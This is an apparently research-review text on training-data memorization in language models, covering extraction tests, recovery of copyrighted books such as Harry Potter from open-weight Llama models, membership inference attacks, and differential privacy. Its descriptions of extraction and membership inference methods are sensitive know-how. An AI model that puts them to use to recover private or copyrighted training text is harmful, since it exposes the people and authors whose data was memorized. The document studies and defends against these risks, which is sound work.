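The standard test, called discoverable extraction, takes 100 tokens of training text and gives the model the first 50. The model continues by greedy decoding, picking the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly. Researchers rarely accept shorter matches as evidence, according to *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026).

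Greedy decoding produces only one output, whereas chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random. Hayes and colleagues therefore introduced probabilistic extraction, which measures how likely the model is to produce the exact continuation. This is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens:

p = Pr[token 51 | tokens 1 to 50] × Pr[token 52 | tokens 1 to 51] × … × Pr[token 100 | tokens 1 to 99]

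Running the whole passage through the model once gives all 50 probabilities without generating any text. The studies described here let the model choose among its 40 most probable tokens at each step, and count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding, since a model that gave every correct token a probability of 80% would produce the whole continuation only about once in 70,000 attempts. To pass, it needs an average of about 87% per token.

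Near-verbatim extraction also accepts small differences, such as up to five insertions, deletions or substitutions of tokens. These measures can disagree about a single passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested Llama 1 13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, on a famous passage about careless people in *The Great Gatsby*:

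| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverable extraction | Is the greedy continuation identical to the original? | No |
| Near-verbatim discoverable extraction | Is the greedy continuation within five token edits of the original? | Yes |
| Probabilistic extraction | How likely is the exact original? | 14.3% |
| Near-verbatim probabilistic extraction | How likely is any continuation within five token edits? | At least 71.6% |

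The model's greedy continuation ended with an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so the passage does not count as memorized under the standard test. Sampling from the model would still reproduce the passage exactly about one time in seven.

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in the training data, and an attacker can succeed at it without recovering any of the text. The simplest attack predicts that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a cutoff. This attack needs only one model, unlike measuring counterfactual memorization. Researchers often score attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

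A model can also reproduce a text because the text is predictable, so careful studies repeat their tests on material the model cannot have trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) formally defines when a reproduced text is valid evidence of memorization. The paper notes that court filings increasingly cite extraction research, but not always with a check that the evidence is valid.

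### What models reproduce from books

Early work by Carlini and colleagues found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the data, and when the prompt includes more of the preceding text. Researchers have also tested deployed products, as in Nasr and colleagues' 2023 study of ChatGPT and *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

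Most of this research reported averages over random passages, which can hide large differences between works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead measured memorization of 200 individual books in 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who had sued Meta.

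A 100-token window moved through each book ten characters at a time, producing about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one continuation whose probability reaches a chosen minimum. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
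|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

All three models were trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, its coverage was below 2% even at the minimum probability of 0.1%.

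A model with high coverage of a book can reproduce it in pieces, but not necessarily as a whole. With *Harry Potter*, though, the researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages in one continuous process. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

The standard test can also miss a lot of memorized text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of preceding text to nearly 80% with 800. For other books, coverage levelled off well short of the full text.

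Two checks suggest that these results reflect memorization and not lucky guesses. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely quoted passages from one such book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. The Llama models reproduced nothing distinctive from books published after their training. In one of those novels, no passage other than boilerplate and popular quotations had a probability above one in a thousand trillion.

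Repetition probably explains much of the variation in memorization, both between books and within them. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, found that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity, and popular books are likely to have more copies and quotations in the training data. In Cooper and colleagues' study of books, the seven largest models, which came from four developers, had all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain quotations that appear widely online. But popular books may also differ from obscure ones in other ways, and nobody outside the companies knows how many copies of each passage the models trained on.

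### Near matches

Measuring near-verbatim extraction is difficult because so many continuations qualify. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, over a trillion continuations differ from a 50-token original in at most two places. Reliably estimating a 0.1% probability by sampling takes about 100,000 attempts per passage.

Cooper and colleagues used beam search, which extends several partial continuations at once and keeps only the most probable, in this case 20. This works because memorized text stays close to the model's first choices. Any token other than the most probable one has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens would bring a continuation's probability below the 0.1% threshold. A continuation that passes the threshold can therefore depart from the model's first choice at most nine times in 50 steps. The search adds up the probabilities of all the near matches it finds.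 The sum is a lower bound on the true figure, and computing it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

For OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the four measures gave these extraction rates on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia:

| Decoding | Exact match | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic | 1.42% | At least 2.57% |

Rates on Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed near zero. The choice of measure changes the result by a factor of four, but even the most inclusive measure counts only about 3% of the training passages as extracted.

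Larger models had more near matches. Counting near matches made 76 more passages of *The Great Gatsby* extractable from Llama 2 7B and 1,606 more from Llama 2 70B. For four fifths of the 1,606, Llama 2 70B could not have produced the exact text, because at least one correct token was not among its 40 most probable. The differences were typically as small as a space next to a dash. The researchers suggest that the models may have trained on several editions, which would again mean repeated text.

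### Inserting texts a known number of times

Wei, Godbole and colleagues isolated the effect of repetition in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, to which they added book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts. They first removed web documents that matched these texts, and they decided at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Differences in memorization between texts with different numbers of copies are therefore due to repetition.

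The table shows how well two membership inference attacks detected passages from little-read books in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. MinK%++, a more refined attack, concentrates on a passage's least probable tokens.

| Copies in the training data | AUC, simple loss attack | AUC, MinK%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 |
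| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 |

A single copy was barely detectable, but 64 copies were almost always detected. Memorization of personal details also rose steeply with the number of copies. After 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always supplied the missing details when the attacker already knew the rest of a biography.

Memorization depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the training set, so the same number had a weaker effect in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion. Models trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training no longer showed signs of memorizing them at the end, while models trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than usual. The larger model memorized texts after fewer copies.

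A book's popularity made almost no difference to extraction when the number of copies was the same. This supports the view that popularity increases extraction from commercial models mainly through repetition. The repetition does not have to be word for word, since models trained on paraphrases of a biography could still supply its personal details. A fact can therefore be common in the data even if no sentence stating it occurs twice.

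Results for rarely repeated texts depended on the measure. At some numbers of copies, there were statistically significant differences in loss but not in exact reproduction. For some sets of test questions, models began to memorize answers after training on one copy.

### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the total capacity of small language models by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 704 bits. Since random strings follow no pattern, any improvement over guessing is memorization. As the training set grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings.

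The number of bits a model can memorize per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* estimated about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels, while the earlier estimate for facts was about two. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised Morris and colleagues' average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

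They then trained models on web text with every duplicate removed. With small training sets, the models could reproduce every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With large ones, the models reproduced training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, which means their successes came from predictable text. Membership inference always did at least as well as extraction, and in some cases it was almost perfect (a score of 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5) even though no passage was extractable.

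The researchers used these results to derive a formula that predicts the success of membership inference from a model's capacity and the size of its training set. They tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using three training sets. The formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For models that train on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as current ones do, the formula predicts that the simple loss attack will do no better than guessing on an average text. This prediction is of little use for judging the risk to unusual texts or the risk from stronger attacks.

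### Text that a model met only once

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for memorized passages among texts that appeared only once in training. They studied Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, whose developers published the training data in order and copies of the models saved at many stages of training. They excluded text that compresses well, such as repeated patterns, because it is easy to reproduce and rarely sensitive. For the rest, they counted the token edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the true next 64 tokens.

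The models had not memorized the vast majority of these texts. Their memory of the rest did not fade steadily as training went on. The number of edits between a model's continuation and the original text rose and fell from one saved copy of the model to the next, with no overall trend. Some continuations were more than 50 edits from the original at one stage and fewer than ten at a later one, although the model had not trained on the text again in between.

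The researchers concluded that these texts had been in the parameters all along, as "latent" memories. They tested this by making small random changes to the earlier model's parameters. The best of 200 such changes often brought back a latent text, but the same procedure failed on texts that the model had never memorized or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model did not bring back the latent texts. A failed extraction test therefore does not prove that a text is gone, although latent texts had noticeably lower loss than forgotten ones.

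Some of these texts may have appeared more than once in the training data. The examples include an automatic reply from a technical support channel and a website disclaimer, both of which probably exist in many similar versions. The check for duplicates looked for matching runs of at least 30 tokens, so it could miss versions whose small differences were closer together than that. The study provides good evidence that latent memories exist, but not that texts that appear only once often become latent memories.

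The persistence of these latent memories is compatible with the Hubble models' forgetting of texts from early in training. The Hubble results are averages over all inserted texts, and latent memories are exceptions that the Hubble tests would not necessarily detect.

### Why singletons rarely show up

The mismatch with the theorems may arise because extraction misses weaker traces of the training data. Suppose training on a passage once raises the average probability of its tokens from 20% to 40%. The model then holds about one bit of information per token, or 50 bits for a 50-token continuation, which is more than enough to encode a phone number. Yet its chance of reciting the continuation is about one in 10²⁰. The theorems concern this kind of information, not recitation. Tests that average over a whole passage can also miss memorization of the few tokens, such as a name or some digits,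 that the rest of the data does not help to predict.

Weak traces exist, since membership inference can succeed where extraction fails, but for large models they appear to be small on average. If the losses on seen and unseen passages follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.539 means one exposure lowered a passage's loss by only about a seventh of a standard deviation.

Limited capacity is a better explanation for most of the gap. If unseen text carries 3 bits per token, then at 3.6 bits per parameter the larger Hubble model could hold at most about a fiftieth of its 500 billion training tokens, even if it stored nothing else. It also trained on most text only once, whereas the image networks that inspired Feldman's theorem trained until they fitted nearly every label.

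Feldman's own measure, whose average equals the generalization gap, leads to the same conclusion. A language model with almost the same loss on its training text as on new text probably has a very small gap, which would mean that it memorized few labels on average. The theorem implies that either the rare labels in such a model's data are predictable or the model makes more errors on rare cases than the best possible learner would. Rare labels may be predictable for grammar, but they are not for arbitrary facts. The models' error on those facts is probably well above near-optimal, though nobody has measured by how much.

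Reciting repeated text is, by definition, largely separate from the memorization in the theorems. If a passage occurs 256 times, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy has a memorization score near zero. A widely copied passage also adds little excess memorization, because an observer who knows the distribution already knows that the passage is common. A model's ability to recite *Harry Potter* is therefore weak evidence for the theorems.

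The underlying process may still be the same. In the Hubble models, detectability increased gradually with the number of copies, and there was no sign of a second mechanism. A model with limited capacity also gains more from storing a passage that recurs often than from storing one that occurs once.

Extraction results neither refute nor confirm the theorems. The theorems apply only to learners with near-optimal error, and a model's ability to reproduce a text is not evidence that memorizing it helped with other texts. In the Hubble models, memorizing test questions did not make the models better at the task. On one benchmark, the models did worse on slightly altered versions of memorized questions than on new ones.

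This means that singletons, though rarely extracted now, may not stay private. A choir treasurer's number that appears on one web page is probably safe from extraction if the model is trained on that page only once among trillions of tokens. The risk is greater if other sites copy the page. If developers improve accuracy on rare facts by using larger models or repeating their data, the theorems imply that the models will have to memorize more singletons, possibly including the treasurer's number.

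## Differential privacy and its cost for rare examples

A developer who wants to keep a model from memorizing singletons can limit how much any one record affects it. Differential privacy (DP) mathematically guarantees such a limit, regardless of an attacker's knowledge or computing power. But the limit also reduces accuracy when only one record contains something the model needs to learn.

### What the guarantee requires

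Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in a single record. A randomized training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set E of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(S) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) is in E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of an outcome. One record can raise that probability by about 10% at epsilon 0.1, 2.7-fold at epsilon 1, and almost 3,000-fold at epsilon 8. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) reports that typical values in practice lie between 1 and 10.

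Delta (δ) is a small extra probability that the definition allows beyond the ratio. It should be far below 1/n for a dataset of n records, because an algorithm that published one random record in full would satisfy the definition with epsilon 0 and delta 1/n.

The privacy unit is whatever counts as one record. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a next-word predictor on posts from 80,000 Reddit users, who averaged 247 posts each. They made the user the unit, so the guarantee covered all of a person's posts together. The unit can also be a fixed length of text, as in Google's language model VaultGemma.

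A guarantee for single records also implies a weaker one for groups of records, called group privacy. For a group of ℓ records, epsilon becomes ℓε and delta grows by a factor of at most ℓe^((ℓ−1)ε). If each Reddit post had been a unit with epsilon 1, the average user, with 247 posts, would have had an epsilon of 247, which guarantees almost nothing. A private model can still learn because the guarantee weakens as groups grow, so it hardly restricts what the model learns from patterns that many records share.

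### Training with clipped gradients and noise

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced DP-SGD, now the standard method for training neural networks privately. Ordinary training takes a small random batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. It then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. DP-SGD modifies this procedure:

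1. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a threshold C, the algorithm shrinks it to length C without changing its direction.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by the batch size.
4. It updates the parameters with the result.
5. A procedure called an accountant adds the privacy cost of this step to the running total.

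Clipping is necessary because gradients have no natural maximum length. After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size.

Adding up the epsilons of thousands of steps would greatly overstate the total. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the original accountant instead adds up statistics of the privacy loss, known as log moments, across steps. Berrada and colleagues give a rough formula in which the total epsilon is proportional to B√T/(σN), where B is the batch size, T the number of steps and N the number of records. Training for four times as many steps therefore only doubles epsilon, and doubling the data halves it.

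### A ceiling on accuracy for singletons

Theorem 4.8 of Feldman's paper shows how differential privacy conflicts with label memorization. This holds even for a weak form of privacy that protects only the label of each example, against an observer who sees a single prediction.

Take a singleton whose label the best possible guess, based on the rest of the data, would get right with probability p. Suppose someone replaces the label with a fixed placeholder before training. The resulting model has no information about the true label, so it predicts that label with probability at most p. The real training set differs from this one in a single label, so the definition of DP gives

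Pr[the model predicts the singleton's label] ≤ e^ε × p + δ

The probability is an average over the labels the singleton might have had. By the long-tail theorem, each singleton the model gets wrong adds τ₁ to the expected error, so the added error is at least τ₁ times the sum of 1 − e^ε p − δ over all singletons.

In the earlier Zipf example with 50,000 subpopulations and ten labels, memorizing singletons lowers the error by about 7.2 percentage points. At epsilon 1, a private learner gets at most 27% of singletons right, so it loses at least 5.8 of those points. Group privacy also limits accuracy to 74% on subpopulations with two training examples, but it sets no limit below 100% for those with three.

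Once e^ε p reaches 1, the bound no longer restricts the learner. With k labels, p is at least 1/k, so this happens by the time ε reaches ln k. The table is for equally likely labels and a negligible δ.

| Possible labels | Ceiling at epsilon 0.5 | Ceiling at epsilon 2 | Ceiling at epsilon 8 | Epsilon at which the ceiling disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | none | none | 0.7 |
| 10 | 16% | 74% | none | 2.3 |
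| 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.74% | none | 6.9 |
| 50,000 | 0.003% | 0.015% | 6% | 10.8 |

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the theorem can restrict it at values of epsilon that would leave an image classifier unrestricted. The restriction is tighter for more surprising tokens. If the rest of the data already makes the next word 50% likely, the theorem stops restricting the model at epsilon 0.7, as it does with two labels. Privacy therefore has little effect on accuracy for grammar and common phrases, but greatly reduces it for names and numbers that occur in only one record.

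A phone number is better analyzed as a whole than digit by digit. Each digit has only ten possible values, so a ceiling on the probability of each digit would reach 100% at an epsilon of about 2.3. But if all ten digits are random and appear in one record, a guess at the whole number has a one in ten billion chance of being right. At epsilon 8, a private model would produce the number with a probability of at most 3 in 10 million, plus delta, which protects the choir's treasurer but also keeps the model from answering correctly.

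### Why smaller groups lose more

Feldman used this ceiling to explain why privacy can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. With epsilon set to ln 6 (about 1.8) and ten equally likely labels, the ceiling on accuracy is 60%, so a private learner gets at least 40% of singletons wrong. Capping memorization scores at 0.5 causes the same loss of accuracy.

Suppose a dataset of 60,000 examples combines two groups of people, each with 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. One group supplies 50,000 of the examples and the other 10,000. By the earlier figures for that cap, privacy adds at least 1.5 percentage points to the larger group's lowest possible error of 1.8%, and at least 3.5 points to the smaller group's 11.3%. Privacy also adds more error for a group with more subpopulations. If two groups supply 50,000 examples each, but one has 25,000 subpopulations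 and the other 5,000, privacy adds at least 3.1 points to the more varied group's lowest possible error of 10.7%, and again at least 1.5 points to the other's.

The added error is 40% of the probability that a new case comes from a subpopulation with exactly one training example. In the dataset of 60,000, that probability is about 4% for the larger group and about 9% for the smaller one. It is higher for the smaller group because that group has fewer examples per subpopulation, so more of its subpopulations have only one.

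Feldman suggests that a developer could even out the loss of accuracy across groups by choosing a different privacy parameter for each one. The people whose records are already the most distinctive would then get a larger epsilon, and so weaker privacy protection.

### Which examples private models get wrong

Experiments have found the unequal losses in accuracy that Feldman's theory predicts. In the clearest one, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of training images of the digit 8 in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of every other digit. Without differential privacy, their network recognized 97% of new 8s. When trained with it at epsilon 6.23, the network recognized 77%, while its accuracy on the digit 2 fell only from 99% to 98%.

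Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%, and so did noise alone, so most of the damage came from combining them. A batch of 256 images contains two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. A clipping threshold of 1 limits each example's gradient to length 1, so the 8s can contribute a total length of at most 2 or 3 to an update and the 2s at most about 28, but the noise is equally strong for both. Without clipping, the 8s would partly make up for their small number, because examples a network still gets wrong have longer gradients.

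The researchers found similar patterns in other data. Private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for those in Standard American English. In the tweet experiment, they had added an emoji that revealed the answer for 90% of the tweets, because private training was otherwise too slow. Group size was not the only factor, since the private model still recognized reptiles well in a set of nature photographs where they were relatively rare. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that on two tabular datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy than the majority.

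Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, trained models at many privacy levels and ranked images by the smallest epsilon at which models classified each one reliably. They compared this ranking with others based on non-private models, such as rankings by how confident the models were and by how much an image had to change before they misclassified it.

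The rankings mostly agreed, but the private models failed on some images that ranked as well represented on the other measures. These included every 1 with serifs in the MNIST training set, an uncommon but valid way to write the digit. The private models also failed on images such as a "shirt" that looked like a dress, which ordinary models had apparently memorized as an exception. Private training suppressed both atypical examples and outliers, as one would expect if a learner cannot tell them apart.

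*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses the process mathematically, using a data model like Xu and Chen's, in which each input combines a signal shared by its class with a part that varies between examples. The network memorizes an example by gradually aligning its parameters with the varying part over many steps. Clipping makes every step smaller, and the added noise disturbs the alignment.

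In these formulas, the noise harms memorization more than it harms learning the shared signal, because the varying part is spread over many more dimensions. Adding more atypical examples to the training set also stops helping once the noise is strong enough. These conclusions come from comparing upper bounds on the error, which does not prove that the error on rare cases is higher. But experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8 support them. Non-private networks were about equally accurate on typical and unusual test images, while private networks were clearly worse on the unusual ones.

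### How much of the loss the theorem explains

None of the losses at these values of epsilon follow from Theorem 4.8. In each experiment, epsilon was above the point at which the ceiling disappears:

| Experiment | Labels | Epsilon at which the ceiling disappears | Epsilon used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov) | 2 | 0.7 | 3.87 and 8.99 |
| Nature photographs (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov) | 8 | 2.1 | 4.67 |
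| MNIST digits (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov) | 10 | 2.3 | 6.23 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 (Zhang, Xie and colleagues) | 10 | 2.3 | 8 |

The 8s in MNIST were not singletons either, since the network had 500 of them to learn from.

A slightly more precise argument gives a limit on singleton accuracy that stays below 100% at any finite epsilon. A model's probabilities for all the labels sum to 1, so it can't give every label a high probability. With K equally likely labels and a negligible delta, this limits accuracy on singletons to e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1). For ten labels, the limit is 40% at epsilon ln 6, so the added errors in Feldman's comparison should be 50% larger. At epsilon 8, however, the limit is 99.7%.

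In Feldman's simplest model, a learner can reach this ceiling with randomized response. For each subpopulation it has seen, the learner predicts the observed label with the permitted probability and a random wrong label otherwise. For subpopulations it hasn't seen, it guesses. This learner satisfies DP if neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record, and at epsilon 8 it loses almost no accuracy.

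The large losses in the experiments must therefore come from DP-SGD itself or from difficulties that the simplest model leaves out. For example, a real learner has no list of subpopulations and has to discover them from the same private data. But at an epsilon of 1 or less, no method can avoid a substantial loss on unpredictable labels.

### Methods that narrow the gap

Some of the loss comes from how the algorithm chooses its steps. Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025), in *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*, point out that the average gradient for a class is proportional to how common the class is. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for every parameter, so it learns rare classes slowly. The optimizer Adam corrects for this by dividing each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In private training, the added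 noise dominates that estimate, and the correction stops working. Since the developer knows how much noise the algorithm added, a variant called DP-AdamBC can subtract the noise's contribution from the estimate.

Tang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 255 classes whose inputs were unrelated to their labels, so a model could fit individual examples only by memorizing them. On classes with 128 examples each, DP-AdamBC reached a training accuracy of 47%, compared with 0% for plain private gradient descent. On classes with eight examples, it reached 9.5%, about nine points more than the plain method. It did worse on the most common class, at 87.5% compared with 100%. The optimizer affects how much a private model memorizes about rare classes, but even the best one fitted few of the rarest labels. The final values of epsilon may have differed, because each optimizer ran until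 its training loss stopped falling.

Other researchers have changed the clipping or the sampling. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a clipping threshold that adapts during training but can't fall below a set minimum. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) tests a version of DP-SGD with importance sampling, which changes how often training draws examples from different groups. This version reduced the differences between groups at the same epsilon, but on a dataset of celebrity faces it also lowered overall accuracy by about eight points. *SoK* (2023) describes evidence that another private method, PATE, treats groups less unequally than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels. PATE trains many models on separate parts of the data and releases only noisy versions of their majority votes.

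The largest improvements have come from pretraining on data outside the privacy guarantee. Berrada and colleagues pretrained image networks on large general collections, then adapted them to new tasks with DP-SGD. They also used much larger batches than usual and averaged the parameters over training. For the X-ray tasks, the table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks an image with a given finding above one without it.

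| Task | Without privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert chest X-rays (AUC) | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays (AUC) | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |
| ImageNet photographs (accuracy) | 89.9% | 88.5% | 86.8% |

The private ImageNet model can reach 86.8% accuracy at epsilon 1 only because its pretrained features and the other images make most labels predictable. With 1,000 equally likely labels, it could label an unpredictable singleton correctly at most 0.27% of the time. The privacy guarantee does not cover the 4 billion public internet images that Berrada and colleagues used for pretraining, and the guarantee in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment likewise did not cover the ImageNet photographs.

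On the MIMIC-CXR X-rays, performance gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were no larger for the private models than for non-private ones. Berrada and colleagues found the same for models they trained from scratch on smaller datasets, and they suggest that the large disparities in earlier work are not inherent to private training. This is good evidence that DP doesn't always harm minorities. But each demographic group contains both common and rare conditions, so a private model can be equally accurate across groups and still do worse on rare conditions in all of them. The researchers also caution that a group may need to be a minimum size for a private model to perform as well on it as a non-private one.

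### Lower bounds that need no long tail

A separate line of theory shows that privacy can greatly increase the number of examples a learner needs, even when no case is rare. It uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, in which the learner knows that the labels follow some rule from a given class. Researchers ask how many examples the learner needs to reach a low error with high probability for every rule in the class and every distribution of the data.

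Without privacy, whether a class of rules can be learned depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Alon and colleagues proved that a class can be learned privately if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts labels one at a time and is told the right answer after each.

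The threshold rules mentioned earlier are the standard example. If the threshold can be any of N values, the VC dimension is 1 but the Littlestone dimension is about log₂ N. A private learner needs at least on the order of log* N examples, where log* N is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm to bring N below 2. This number grows extremely slowly and is only 5 for N = 2^65,536, but it has no upper limit, so private algorithms cannot learn thresholds when there are infinitely many to choose from.

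In *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning*, Dharangutte and Sanyal (2026) proved that when a class contains several independent hard problems, the numbers of examples a private learner needs for each can add up. For example, learning a box in d dimensions involves a threshold problem in every dimension and takes on the order of d × log* N examples. The earlier lower bound was only d + log* N. They also constructed pairs of classes that have the same VC and Littlestone dimensions but need different numbers of examples for private learning, so these two dimensions do not determine how many are needed.

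Their results left open the conjecture that a private learner never needs more examples than a polynomial in the VC dimension and log* of the Littlestone dimension. Private learning would then require few examples for every class with a small VC dimension and a Littlestone dimension of any realistic size. In November, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) disproved this conjecture in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*. They constructed classes with VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L for which a private learner at epsilon 1 needs on the order of L log L examples, while a non-private learner needs only a constant number for the same accuracy.

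The proof uses a hidden nested sequence of m sets of words, each contained in the next, where m = L − 2. Each training example identifies one of these sets, chosen uniformly at random. Without a privacy requirement, a learner needs only one example to name a word in the largest set, because every word in the set that example identifies is also in the largest set.

A private algorithm can't rely on any single example. Any correct word first appears at some level of the sequence. Without the examples from that level, (m + 1)⁴ sets could fill the gap, each adding different words, so the algorithm has at most a 1/(m + 1)⁴ chance of naming a word that first appears there. By group privacy, k examples from the level can raise this chance by a factor of at most e^(kε), apart from a term for delta. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of log m examples per level, or m log m in total. The rest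 of the proof shows that any accurate private learner for the class can be used to solve the word task.

This is the inequality behind Theorem 4.8, applied to groups of examples, but the difficulty has a different source. The rest of the data does not reveal the labels of Feldman's singletons, so even a non-private learner has to memorize them. In Stemmer and Tsfadia's problem, all levels are equally common and a few examples reveal enough to predict well on all of them. The difficulty there arises because privacy prevents the learner from relying on those few examples.

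The PAC bounds apply to the hardest distribution for each class, and some of the classes are highly artificial, so the bounds don't predict the loss on a particular dataset. But they show that a private learner may need far more data than a non-private one, even when the dataset contains plenty of examples of every kind of case.

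## Language models trained with differential privacy

The best evidence on the practical drawbacks of differential privacy for language models comes from VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. Google used DP-SGD throughout pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text, so the privacy guarantee covers everything the model trained on. According to Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, it was the largest open model pretrained this way at the time of its release. No larger one seems to have appeared since. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, June 2026) still used it as the example of differential privacy at production scale.

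### Small models and large batches

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to the sum of a batch's gradients regardless of the batch's size, so the average over a larger batch is less noisy. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, studied how developers can best use this. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in masked words, at 18 noise levels, and fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of training steps and the noise in the average gradient. A developer can calculate that noise from epsilon, the number of people in the dataset, the batch size and the number of steps, then use the function to find the best private model for a given computing budget.

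For a fixed amount of computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters and the best non-private one about 10 billion. Non-private developers commonly train on about 20 tokens per parameter, but for private training with an epsilon between 1 and 10, a good ratio is typically 1,000 to 100,000. One reason is that DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so a larger model receives more noise in total, while clipping limits each example's gradient to the same maximum length regardless of model size.

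Extra computing power also eventually stops helping. With text from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, the loss levels off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model size of 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take text from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

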